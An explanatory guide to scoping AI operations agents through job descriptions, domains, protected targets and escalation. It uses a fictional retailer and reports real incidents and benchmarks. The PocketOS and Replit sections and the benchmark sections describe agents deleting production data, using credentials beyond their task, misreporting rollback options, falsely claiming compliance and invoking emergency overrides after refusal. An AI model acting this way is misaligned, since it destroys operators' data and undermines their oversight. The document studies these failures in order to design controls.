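# Writing a job description for an AI operations agent

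## What an agent job description is

An agent job description is a document that sets the limits of an AI agent's work in IT or network operations. It lists the systems the agent may work on, the information it may rely on and the actions it may take, and specifies when the agent must stop and whom it must call. The agent is software that connects a large language model to the tools engineers use to inspect and change live computers and networks. Those tools usually allow far more than an organisation wants software to do on its own, so the document sets an authority boundary between what the agent may do alone and what needs a human decision.

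This example uses a fictional retailer and invented figures. The retailer has 400 stores, each with a router that carries traffic between the store and the outside world over a main link and a backup link. Every till depends on a card-payment service hosted in two data centres. The retailer wants an agent to handle store connection faults, and its network team has to write down what that agent may do.

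### The work of an operations team

Operations teams watch running services and repair them when they fail. Monitoring software collects measurements and raises alerts. ITIL (2011), a widely used body of guidance on managing IT services, defines an alert as a notification that something has reached a threshold, changed or failed. An alert often reports only a symptom. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, distinguishes symptoms (what is broken) from causes (why), and points out that the same event can be either. Slow database reads are a symptom to the database engineer but a cause to the engineer investigating a slow website. At the retailer, lost packets on a store's link cause the till timeouts that the payments team sees, but they are a symptom to the network team, which still has to find out why the link is losing them.

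Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to an IT service or a reduction in its quality. To judge how much reduction matters, teams set a service-level objective, a target for some measured quantity. Suppose the retailer wants each store's connection to be usable for 99.9% of trading hours, and a store trades 360 hours a month (both figures invented). The remaining 0.1%, about 22 minutes a month, is the error budget, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as the rate at which a team may miss its target. A fault that waits 20 minutes for an engineer to wake up and log in uses nearly all of it, and much of the appeal of an agent is that it can start work without that wait.

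Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes diagnosis as a loop in which the engineer gathers observations, forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them, either against the observed state of the system or by changing the system in a controlled way and watching the result. In a major outage, Google tells its engineers to get the service working as well as possible before they look for the root cause. The action that restores service may not fix the cause. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in IT operations by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a new release of payment software that keeps filling memory. Restarting the software brings response times down for a while, but only going back to the previous release removes the fault.

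Both of those acts are changes, which the service-management glossary of CERN, the physics laboratory, defines as any addition, modification or removal that could affect a service. Organisations control changes because changes also cause incidents. A change advisory board may help assess and schedule the larger ones. For routine work, organisations use runbooks. *REL08-BP01 Use runbooks for standard activities such as deployment*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines these as predefined procedures for specific outcomes. If a change goes wrong, a rollback returns the system to the state recorded beforehand.

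People also escalate incidents, and Emory University distinguishes two ways of doing so. Functional escalation moves an incident to a team with more expertise, while hierarchical escalation brings in management because the incident is serious or is taking too long. An agent also needs to escalate when it has found the right fix but lacks the authority to apply it, a situation human experts meet less often.

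### What an agent adds

Older automation, such as a script or a prediction model, takes the same inputs in the same order for every incident and returns a score, a label or a predefined repair. An operational agent, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, keeps a running list of candidate causes, calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next step. That step can be another query, a test, a change, a call to a human or a decision to stop.

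When a store's tills begin to time out, the agent queries the router and finds that the main link is losing 8% of its packets (an invented figure). The cause could be a damaged cable, a fault at the link provider or a bad configuration change. The agent looks up recent changes and finds none at this store, so it checks the provider's status and requests readings from neighbouring stores. If those stores are losing packets too, a provider fault becomes more likely than a damaged cable. Because nobody wrote this sequence in advance, an agent can cope with unfamiliar faults, but nobody can approve its behaviour by reading through a script.

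Zhao and colleagues express the limit on such a loop in one condition. Write $d_t$ for the agent's decision at time $t$. If that decision is to take an action $a_t$, then

$$d_t = a_t \;\Rightarrow\; a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}},$$

where $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$ is the set of actions open to the agent without a new human decision. Further observations can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but they cannot enlarge the set. This is the authority boundary in symbols, and the job description is where people decide what belongs inside it.

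### Reading, proposing and executing

"Access to the router" can mean three different kinds of authority. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's tools by the kind of authority they give it. Read tools retrieve evidence, propose tools produce reports, plans or draft configurations, and execute tools apply changes to a live system.

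With authority only to read, the retailer's agent examines the failing store's router and reports that the main link is the likely cause. If it is wrong, an engineer loses time on a bad lead. With authority to propose, it also drafts a change that would move the store's traffic to the backup link, and includes the current settings and the steps for undoing the move. An engineer decides whether to apply the change, but a tired one may approve a draft that is plausible and wrong. With authority to execute, the agent moves the traffic itself. If the backup link turns out to be dead, the store's slow card payments stop completely, and the engineers learn of it afterwards.

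A human may approve each action before the agent runs it, or approve a class of actions once and let the agent run them when certain conditions hold. In a job description, an approved action is the second kind, a named operation that the agent may carry out under stated conditions without a new human decision. This kind is rarer in published work. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models and classified each by what it did under evaluation. Fourteen only advised a human, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes.

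The line between reading and executing needs some care because some diagnostic steps affect the system being tested. Google warns that active tests can have side effects; for example, turning on detailed logging can worsen the slowness under investigation. A test that floods a store's weak network link with traffic counts as an action, even if the tool's menu lists it under "diagnostics".

### The five fields

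A job description for the retailer's agent needs five fields.

- The domain is the set of systems, services, environments and times in which the agent may work. Without it, permission to repair a store router can stretch to a data-centre router that accepts the same commands.
- Allowed inputs are the sources of information the agent may use, each with its purpose. Without them, an outdated wiki page or a stranger's comment in a ticket can carry the same weight as a live reading from the router.
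- Approved actions are the operations the agent may carry out alone, with their conditions. If the field is empty or vague, the tool's permissions become the policy, and whatever the login allows, the agent may do.
- Stop conditions are checkable circumstances in which the agent must cease acting, whatever it believes the right fix to be. Without them, an agent whose first repair fails may simply try another, on a network that its own changes have already altered.
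- The escalation path gives the person or role who takes over each kind of decision, and the evidence that goes with it. Without it, a stopped agent leaves a fault that nobody knows they own.

The fields depend on one another. For example, switching a store to its backup link is harmless or reckless depending on which stores are in the domain, which readings count as proof that the backup works, and what happens if the switch fails.

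### How published templates compare

The phrase "job description" is already in use for agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* calls for one for every agent and rates the risk of not having one as high. Its template has seven entries: a name and identifier, the primary purpose, stakeholders, an autonomy level, success criteria with measurable targets, out-of-scope topics, and escalation procedures. The success criteria are worth borrowing because they cover business outcomes as well as technical ones, so a support agent with a response-time target also has a target for problems resolved. For the retailer, the number of links switched would be a poor measure if the tills still could not take cards.

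As a statement of authority, though, the template lacks detail in most of the areas that matter for a network. It has no entry for allowed inputs. It describes the domain by topics to avoid, which suits an agent that answers questions better than one that changes routers, since two routers can fall under the same topic but differ greatly in what depends on them. Instead of named actions, it has an autonomy level on a scale of observer, assistant, autonomous, orchestrator and innovator. An engineer cannot tell from "autonomous" whether the agent may restart a router at noon. The template covers stopping only as failure handling, for when a request is out of scope, a tool is unavailable or the agent cannot produce a confident response. That last trigger is weak because it will not stop an agent that is confidently wrong.

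Bilal and colleagues start from the controls around the agent. Their "assurance contract" has five parts,

$$C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k),$$

where $k$ is the level of autonomy. $T$ is the set of permitted tools, $R$ the evidence the agent must collect before it concludes or acts, and $G$ the set of gates, which are checks outside the model that allow or refuse an action before it runs. $U$ covers rollout, rollback and audit, and $B$ is a set of budgets for tool use, time, uncertainty and risk. A gate weighs the proposed action against the evidence so far, the organisation's policy and a list of properties that must always hold, such as "every open store can reach a payment data centre". It returns 1 to allow the action and 0 to refuse it.

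Anyone with the agent's evidence trace, which records each tool call and its result, can check whether a run kept to the contract. The trace must contain the required evidence and show that the run stayed within budget, executed only actions that had passed their gates, and followed the agreed protocol for rollout, rollback and audit.

| Part of the assurance contract | Nearest field in the job description | What the author still has to add |
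|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Approved actions | The operations and targets each tool may be used for |
| Required evidence | Allowed inputs | Other sources the agent may use, and for what purpose |
| Gates | Conditions on approved actions; stop conditions | Who decides after a refusal |
| Rollout, rollback and audit | Conditions on approved actions | The state to restore, and how long to watch the store afterwards |
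| Budgets | Stop conditions | Stops tied to particular services, such as card payments |
| No separate part | Domain | Sites, devices, environments and hours |
| No separate part | Escalation path | A named role for each kind of decision |

The fit is inexact in places. For instance, required evidence is a duty, because the agent must check the backup link before switching to it, while an allowed input is a permission, because the agent may consult past tickets if they help. Bilal and colleagues' pseudocode escalates the case whenever a stop rule fires or a gate check fails, but they leave each deployment to decide who receives it. They propose the contract as a template and do not report that any operator has put all of it into practice.

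*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), which presents a method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, offers a third wording, the "Agent Operating Envelope". The envelope sets the permitted and prohibited actions, the approvals required, the accounts, data and tools in scope, the operating limits, and the conditions for escalation and for withdrawing the agent's authority. *AI-GRACE* also rates independence from 0 to 4, but treats the rating as a summary and uses the envelope to define what the agent may do. That seems right, since one agent can hold different authority for different actions. The envelope also sets how long the mandate lasts, which is useful and which the five fields do not require. *AI-GRACE* illustrates the method with a fictional bank and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it empirically.

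Unlike these three documents, *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) covers the parts of a router. It concerns agents that can change a network device without a human approving each action, and it supplies several terms that a job description can use directly. An action registry is the fixed catalogue of everything the agent can do. An operator allow list is the part of that catalogue that a particular operator has approved for autonomous use. A protected target is a resource the agent may never change, such as the interface engineers use to reach the router. The registry describes the agent's ability and the allow list describes its authority, a distinction that exists whatever protocol connects the agent to its tools.

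This text is an Internet-Draft, a working document filed with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Employees of Arrcus, a network vendor, submitted it as individuals on 25 March 2026, and no IETF group has adopted or endorsed it. Such drafts are valid for six months at most, and this one gives two expiry dates, 25 September in its header and 29 August in its body. Both have passed and no second version seems to have appeared, so by its own dates the draft has lapsed. Its capitalised MUSTs are a vendor's proposals and not binding, but they are useful because they are specific enough to argue with.

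### Who writes, approves and owns it

AWS wants technical and business stakeholders to complete the job description together and both sign it. It also wants a named individual as owner and a review every quarter. Both signatures matter because the two sides know different things. For example, an engineer can tell whether a switch to the backup link is reversible, but someone from the business has to decide whether a store may lose card payments for a minute during the switch.

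At the retailer, a senior network engineer writes the job description, since the network team knows the routers and takes the calls when they fail. Three people approve it: the head of network operations, the head of store operations, and the manager of the payment service, who didn't ask for the agent but would be hit hardest by its mistakes. The head of network operations is then responsible for keeping it current.

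Smith and Pai would forbid an agent to alter its configuration, its governance rules or its action catalogue, or to accept changes to its rules that the AI model suggests. If the retailer's agent keeps stopping at a condition that its engineers come to think is too strict, the agent may report how often it stops. Relaxing the condition requires a new version of the document and the same three signatures.

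## Why connecting an agent to tools is not enough

Before the retailer's agent can repair a store connection, engineers have to connect the agent to the routers. One widely used standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a server offers tools to a language model. In the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the parameters it accepts. The software that runs the agent gets the list of tools from the server. The model picks one and fills in the parameters, and the server carries out the call and returns a result.

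In MCP's format, the retailer's tool for moving a store to its backup link could look like this (an invented definition):

```json
{
  "name": "switch_to_backup",
  "description": "Move a store's traffic from its main link to its backup link",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "store": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 400 }
    },
    "required": ["store"],
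    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The server also needs a credential, such as a password or token, that the routers accept. Once the server has one, the agent can call the tool with store number 212 and get back the result that the store is on its backup link.

MCP requires servers to check their inputs, control access and limit how often an agent can call a tool, and it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. But the previous revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and those principles include a user's consent before any tool runs. A retailer that wants faults repaired at 3 a.m. without waking an engineer will leave that consent step out on purpose.

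A successful result proves only that the call worked. The network team still has to know whether switching links was the right repair for store 212, whether this was a good time to do it, whether the agent had enough evidence that the main link was at fault, and who answers for the lost sales if it was wrong. The schema covers none of this. Governments have noticed the last problem in particular. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named "accountability gaps" among the new risks in guidance on agents that it released with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from four allied countries.

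### A credential usually permits more than the task needs

An agent's capability is whatever its tools and credentials let it do. This rarely matches its authority, because people tend to create credentials for broader work than any single task, or choose the broadest credential available to avoid trouble later.

Suppose the retailer's network team uses one administrator login for every router in the 400 stores and both data centres. The agent only needs to switch store links, but that login would also let it erase a data-centre router's configuration. Even if the job description forbids this, the agent will still be able to do it unless it has a narrower credential or something between it and the login prevents it.

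Model Context Protocol's draft authorisation rules recommend that software request only the permissions its operations need. A server may also list different tools for different callers, so it can hide the tools that an agent with a narrow credential shouldn't use. This is good advice, but following it depends on which permissions the underlying system offers. If the retailer's routers have only two grades of login, read-only and full administrator, nobody can issue a credential that only allows switching links. The team can instead keep the administrator login on the server and give the agent only the `switch_to_backup` tool.

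### A valid call can do harm at the wrong moment

An agent uses the same tool, parameters and credential every time it switches a store to its backup link, but whether it should switch depends on the time of day and the state of the main link. Suppose that switching interrupts the store's connection for 40 seconds (an invented figure). Nobody notices at 3 a.m., but at noon on a Saturday every till stops taking cards. That may be worth it if the main link is nearly dead, but it plainly isn't if the link is only dropping the occasional packet.

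MCP has labels for a tool's riskiness, called annotations, but they describe the tool, not the situation in which it is used. A March 2026 post from the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains the four that bear on risk, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same parameters, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a developer leaves the labels off, the specification defaults to the worst case on all four. A developer at the retailer could honestly label the link switch as non-destructive, which would be true on most nights but false on the night the backup link was down.

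The maintainers call these labels hints and warn against relying on them to enforce limits, partly because a server can falsely label a destructive tool as read-only. They also point out that a tool's risk depends on what other tools the agent has. At the retailer, reading a router's configuration and sending a message to the link provider are each fairly safe on their own. An agent that can do both could send the provider a configuration with passwords in it.

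The protocol's error handling leaves another gap. If a tool rejects a call because a value is out of range or a business rule forbids it, the specification recommends passing the error back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. That works well for a mistyped date, but badly if the router has refused a switch because an engineer is halfway through another change. The engineer does not want the agent to adjust the call and try again. MCP leaves it to whoever deploys the agent to decide which refusals end its work.

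### Shell access leaves the choice of command to the model

A shell is a text interface that runs whatever command it receives. Instead of `switch_to_backup`, the retailer could give its agent a tool called `run_command`, whose parameters are a router and the text of a command. The Model Context Protocol specification includes a similar pair of example tools. `get_weather` takes a location, while `execute_sql` takes a database query as free text. A schema can check that the query is text, but not whether it reads one row or deletes a table.

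A model that makes a mistake with `switch_to_backup` can switch the wrong store to its backup, or switch the right store at the wrong time. These mistakes are serious, but there are few enough that an engineer can think through all of them. A mistake with `run_command` can wipe a configuration or cut engineers off from the router. The head of network operations can approve `switch_to_backup` after reading its code once, but approving `run_command`, which gives the model a shell, would mean approving every command a model might write.

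A general shell saves engineers from writing and testing a narrow tool for each task, and it lets the agent make unusual repairs that would otherwise need a human. A sensible compromise is to give the agent many typed tools for reading and few that change anything, since having to call someone when a repair tool is missing is less serious than a store losing its connection because of a tool the agent didn't need. A general shell undermines this compromise even if the team intends it only for diagnosis, because it doesn't separate commands that read from commands that destroy. It can also use any token on the same machine.

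### The PocketOS deletion

Because of this last problem, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its database in April 2026. Its founder described the incident a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account the following week (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts are compatible on the main steps.

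1. A coding agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for tests. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
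4. It used a general command-line program to send a deletion request, with that token, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The API ran the request immediately.
5. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. The backups attached to the volume disappeared with it. By Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, because the newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on the Sunday that the data was back, and credited Railway's chief executive with restoring it within 30 minutes of stepping in.

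The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power because Railway offered no way to limit one. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Even the narrowest token he describes restricts only where it can be used, not which operations it can perform, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

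Each step touches a field that a job description would have contained, and most also had a technical limit missing.

| What the agent did | Field that applied | Technical limit that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on after the credential mismatch | Stop condition, with escalation to a developer | A halt in the agent's software after a credential failure |
| Took a token from an unrelated file | Allowed inputs: neither the file nor the token was for this task | Storage for tokens that the agent could not read |
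| Decided to delete a volume | Approved actions: a list for this task had no reason to include deletion | A token that could change domains and nothing else |
| Reached production from a staging task | Domain: staging only | A token that worked only in staging |
| Destroyed data and backups in one call | Conditions on approved actions: a tested way back | A delay before deletion took effect, for backups as well |

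Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older API route that the agent called did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. It also recommends its own MCP server, which offers predefined tools and keeps no tokens on disk. The predefined tools keep an agent from running commands that nobody anticipated, but it can still use one of them on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

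PocketOS did have written rules. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it said it had broken, including one against guessing and one against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. This list is weak evidence about the cause, although many readers took it as a confession, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for nearly anything after the event. The git rule also didn't cover what the agent did. Git keeps track of versions of code, and a request to delete a storage volume is not a git command. So the agent ignored its instructions, but the prohibition also had a gap. A list of approved actions avoids this gap because anything not on the list is off limits.

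### Whether a written instruction is enough

An incident at Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software, is a clearer test because the instruction was less ambiguous. In July 2025, on his ninth day of trying out the platform, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", Tom's Hardware reported. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, rather than by giving the agent a more emphatic instruction. In a post quoted by NDTV, he said the change was meant "to prevent this categorically".

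Two incidents cannot show how often agents break rules, so researchers build situations in which an agent can reach its goal only by breaking one. For *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) wrote 97 office scenarios in seven fictional organisations, such as a payment that still lacks a second signature or a shared computer on which another team's job is running. They ran 12 open models through them, for 13,968 runs in total. In some runs the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to, and in others the user stated it in the instruction. The researchers also varied the pressure to finish. In the "persistence" condition, the agent was told to see the task through, and an automatic message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

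The agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in a document and in 4.7% when it was in the user's instruction. Under persistence, those rates were 43.6% and 8.5%. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the agent had been shown the text of the rule before it first used a work tool. In a sample that another model classified, the agent had usually written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

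If the retailer puts the job description on an internal wiki and tells the agent to consult it, the agent is in the worse of the two positions. The agent's limits should therefore also appear in the instructions it receives at the start of every task. Even that is not enough, because 8.5% is far too high for a rule protecting card payments.

Models varied widely around these averages. With the rule in a document and persistence on, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Across all models, the final report falsely claimed compliance in 60 of the 178 violations that the researchers examined closely. An engineer who read only those reports would have missed these violations.

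*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicts with rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model relabelled the other 25 patients' results as data errors and overwrote them with invented values. A panel of four models judged each run and counted only violations that looked intentional. Across 12 models, the violation rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models were at 25% or above.

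Opus 4.7's zero failures in 40 scenarios are encouraging, particularly since an earlier version of the model deleted PocketOS's data. But with so few scenarios, the result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 9%. Li and colleagues also compared models with their predecessors and found that the failure rate had risen in four product families and fallen in five. A team that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore test the agent against the rules again.

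Neither study measures how often an agent would break rules on an ordinary night at the retailer. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark does not estimate incident rates in real use, and none of their scenarios comes from IT operations. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they designed every task so that obeying a rule meant falling short of the goal. The approvers were away and the agents had no tool for reaching a colleague, so the only correct ending was to stop and report. An agent that could escalate to a person would have a better option and would probably break fewer rules, but this experiment could not show that.

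### Whether access control makes the document redundant

For any limit that a permission can express, the retailer should use the permission rather than a written rule in the job description, because agents break written rules but cannot use access they do not have. A token that worked only in staging would have saved PocketOS's database whatever the agent had read or decided.

But access control typically checks who is asking, for which operation, and on which target. Suppose the retailer has limited its agent's access well. The agent has no shell, only the `switch_to_backup` tool, which works only on store routers. In an invented incident, store 212's main link starts losing 8% of its packets while a technician in the store is replacing the backup cable. The router still lists the backup link as available because that link's modem has power. The agent requests the switch. The agent, operation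 and target are all permitted, so the request goes through and the tills, which had been slow, go offline.

A gate can and should refuse a switch while the store has an open maintenance ticket. But someone first has to decide that an open ticket takes priority over a failing link, and whether the technician on site may overrule it. The job description records those decisions, and the gate enforces them. Without the document, the next engineer to edit the gate can't tell whether the rule was deliberate or accidental. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) likewise keeps authentication and authorisation as necessary protections, while warning that established defences do not adequately address the risks of agents.

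Access control also doesn't determine what an agent does after a refusal. At PocketOS, the trouble began when a credential did not match and the agent went looking for another. In the sample that Lee and colleagues examined, agents most often committed violations by using an emergency option after the normal route was closed. In one run, the user had told the agent not to revoke a security certificate without a particular manager's approval. The agent tried to approve the request from its own account, and the tool rejected the attempt. After the fourth automatic message, the agent revoked the certificate through the emergency option, and all nine services that used it lost their secure connections to one another. Every emergency option in the benchmark required a reason, but a model can always write one. The retailer should leave any such override out of the agent's version of a tool, and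 the agent's job description should tell it to stop and call the network engineer on duty when a change is refused.

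## Setting the domain and marking critical services

The domain is the first field to write, because the others refer to it.

### Writing the domain

The retailer's network team can write the domain in five steps.

1. List each system by its identifier in the inventory, the organisation's record of its equipment. A phrase like "store routers" leaves the agent to decide what counts as one. A name pattern is also risky. Every store router's name begins with `st`, but so does `staging-core-1`.
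2. Name the environments. The PocketOS agent had a task in staging and a token that worked in production, so "staging only" has to be an explicit entry with its own credential.
3. State the hours, the time zone and the change windows, which are the periods set aside for planned work. The agent should usually keep out of the engineers' change windows, since two parties changing the same router can each mistake the other's work for a fault. If the company freezes changes before Christmas, the domain must also state whether the freeze covers repairs.
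4. List the exclusions.
5. Deny everything that is not on the list.

The result for the retailer might look like this (all values invented):

```yaml
domain:
  version: 14
  reviewed: 2026-12-01
  default: deny
  environment: store-production
  may_change: store-routers-v14       # 397 inventory numbers
  may_propose: hub-routers-v14        # 3 inventory numbers
  may_read: datacentre-routers-v14    # 4 inventory numbers
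  hours: all day, every day, including the Christmas freeze
  closed: Tuesdays 01:00-04:00, store's local time
  excluded:
    - network controller
    - shared route policy
    - DNS, identity and card-payment servers
    - alarm lines and emergency phones in stores
```

Listing exclusions matters even when the default is to deny, because the list of allowed systems grows. Smith and Pai would let an agent take an action only if it appears in both the action registry and the operator's allow list, and a block list would override both. Their lists cover actions, but the same rule works for systems. If an engineer later adds a group of servers to the domain and one of them is an excluded DNS server, that server stays excluded.

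The network controller is on the exclusion list because it sends settings to every router. An agent that may change the controller can therefore change the routers in all 400 stores and both data centres, even if the agent's domain contains only the controller. Smith and Pai confine an agent to the device it runs on, or to devices explicitly assigned to it, and bar it from changing controllers or neighbouring routers.

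### Protected targets

The agent may not change protected targets, even on a router in its domain, mostly because engineers need those targets to reach the router. If the agent breaks a store's card payments, an engineer can log in and undo the change, but if it also breaks the login, someone has to drive to the store.

Smith and Pai permanently protect three classes of resource:

- management interfaces, which engineers use to administer the router separately from its normal traffic;
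- loopback interfaces, which are virtual interfaces that often serve as the router's identity and as an address for managing it;
- anything else that the operator lists.

They also forbid changes to configuration that could affect engineers' access. This covers routing policies, access lists on management interfaces, login settings, and the router's DNS and clock services. The clock matters because a router with the wrong time can reject a valid security certificate as expired.

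The draft identifies protected interfaces using both name patterns and an exact list. The patterns match any name that contains "mgmt", "management" or "loopback", or that begins with "lo". But vendors and operators use different names, and the patterns would miss `fxp0`, the management interface on some Juniper routers. An exact list catches `fxp0`, but only on routers that somebody has remembered to add. The patterns give some protection to new routers that nobody has listed yet.

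A match of either kind protects the target, however severe the fault and whatever the AI model recommends. If the matching fails, Smith and Pai treat the target as protected. The patterns will sometimes protect too much. For example, an interface called `london-main` begins with "lo", so the agent could not repair it and an engineer would have to. That mistake is tolerable, but a loose pattern in the list of systems the agent may change could let it change a system it shouldn't, so that list should contain only exact identifiers.

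The draft fits small sites less well. Many have no separate management connection, so engineers reach the router over the same links that carry ordinary traffic. If the retailer's stores work this way, switching links could cut the engineers off, so a literal reading of the draft's ban on affecting their access would forbid the agent's main repair. The retailer could install a separate mobile connection for engineers in every store, but that would be expensive. Otherwise it has to write an exception for the link switch and set the router to undo the switch automatically if the engineers' systems cannot reach it within two minutes (an invented figure).

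### Finding the critical services

A service is critical if its failure would cause harm that the organisation has decided an agent may not risk on its own. The rating should start from that harm, because the equipment is a poor guide to it. Losing a cheap server that translates names into addresses can do more harm than losing an expensive router.

The heads of store operations and the payment service therefore rate outages before anyone discusses devices. As an invented example, they might rate the loss of card payments as ordinary in one store, serious in two to nine, and critical in ten or more. They also rate the loss of engineers' remote access as critical, since every other repair depends on it. The agent may change ordinary components on its own, propose changes to serious ones, and only read from critical ones.

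The network team then follows each service down to whatever it needs in order to work. A card payment needs the store's router and link, the core routers that connect the data centres, and the payment servers. It also needs DNS, the system that turns a server's name into an address, and the identity service, which checks the logins of people and software. Each component takes the highest rating of anything that depends on it, directly or through other components. If $S(c)$ is the set of services that fail when component $c$ fails, and $h(s)$ is the harm rating of service $s$, then

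$$r(c) = \max_{s \in S(c)} h(s).$$

| Component | What stops if it fails | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Router at store 212 | Card payments in one store | Ordinary |
| Router at hub store 31, which carries traffic for five smaller stores | Card payments in six stores | Serious |
| Shared route policy | Card payments in up to 400 stores | Critical |
| DNS | Card payments everywhere, and many engineers' tools | Critical |
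| Identity service | Card payments everywhere, and engineers' logins | Critical |
| Core router in a data centre | Card payments everywhere, if the other data centre is down | Critical |

The shared route policy shows why the team has to trace dependencies. A route policy is a set of rules that determines which paths a router accepts and prefers, and all 400 of the retailer's store routers load the same copy. When store 212's traffic takes a bad path, the agent could correct the preference on that store's router or edit the shared policy. The two edits may be nearly identical, and either might fix the problem, but a mistake in the shared policy can take the whole chain offline instead of affecting only store 212.

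The rule takes the maximum rating, which does not add up small harms, so it needs the outage thresholds. If the retailer had only rated each store's card payments separately, all 400 ratings would be ordinary, their maximum would be ordinary, and the route policy would have been rated safe to change. The team therefore has to rate the large outage as a service in its own right. For the same reason, the ratings do not prevent an agent from making a bad change to 50 ordinary routers one after another, so the team also needs to limit how many stores the agent may change in a given time.

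Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Either of the retailer's data centres can handle all card payments, so on a normal day the failure of one core router stops nothing. The team should rate each core router as if its partner had already failed, because the agent will eventually be working when that is the case.

DNS and identity services need particular care because the people who would fix a mistake in them also depend on them. In October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. The company's DNS servers then became unreachable, and engineers lost many of the internal tools they would normally use to fix outages.

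### When the inventory is wrong

The domain is only as accurate as the inventory and dependency map behind it. Zhao and colleagues note that a method for ranking faulty services assumes that the map of those services is current. But the relationships between services, machines, routes and owners change whenever a team deploys new software or adds capacity. They conclude that an agent needs a versioned model of its resources that links all of these to what the business does.

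Default denial protects against only some of these errors. If the retailer opens a new store and nobody adds its router to the list, the agent refuses to work on it and an engineer handles the fault. Default denial doesn't help when a router stays on the list but its role changes. Suppose an engineer connects four temporary Christmas shops through the router at store 118. The map still marks that router as ordinary. The agent switches the router's link, as it is permitted to do, and card payments drop out in five shops, although the approvers had accepted that risk for only one.

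Several routine checks can find such errors:

- Every night, a script compares the list with the live network. It reports any router that does not answer, any whose serial number has changed, and any device on the network that the inventory does not contain.
- Another script compares the dependency map with observed traffic. Store 118's router would stand out because it had begun to forward traffic from addresses outside its own store.
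- During planned maintenance, when engineers switch a component off anyway, they note what stops working and compare it with the map.
- The gate refuses all changes if the list is more than a week old (an invented limit), so a broken update cannot go unnoticed for months.

Traffic records miss rarely used dependencies, such as a backup path or a month-end job, so the maintenance check is worth doing even though it happens less often.

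When a check finds a mismatch, the router should leave the domain automatically and return only after an engineer has reviewed it. Cuneo and colleagues treat changes to an agent's authority similarly. A changed dependency triggers a targeted reassessment, and a protective response may narrow or suspend what the agent does, but any expansion needs a new decision. The agent must therefore not have write access to the inventory, because it could extend its own domain without a new decision by reclassifying a data-centre router as a store router.

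### Operating conditions in automated driving

Engineers of automated vehicles faced a similar problem earlier. SAE International's vehicle industry standard J3016 uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, which can include places, times of day, weather, and types of road or traffic. A driverless taxi's domain might be certain city streets, in daylight, without snow.

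Places and times correspond to the routers and hours in the retailer's document. Weather is the more useful idea to borrow, because a list of routers and hours doesn't cover changing conditions. Store 212's router may be on the list, and the time may be within the permitted hours, while a provider outage is making links across the region fail and recover every few minutes. A network team that borrows from automated driving would add conditions such as "no regional outage in progress", along with the source used to determine whether each one holds.

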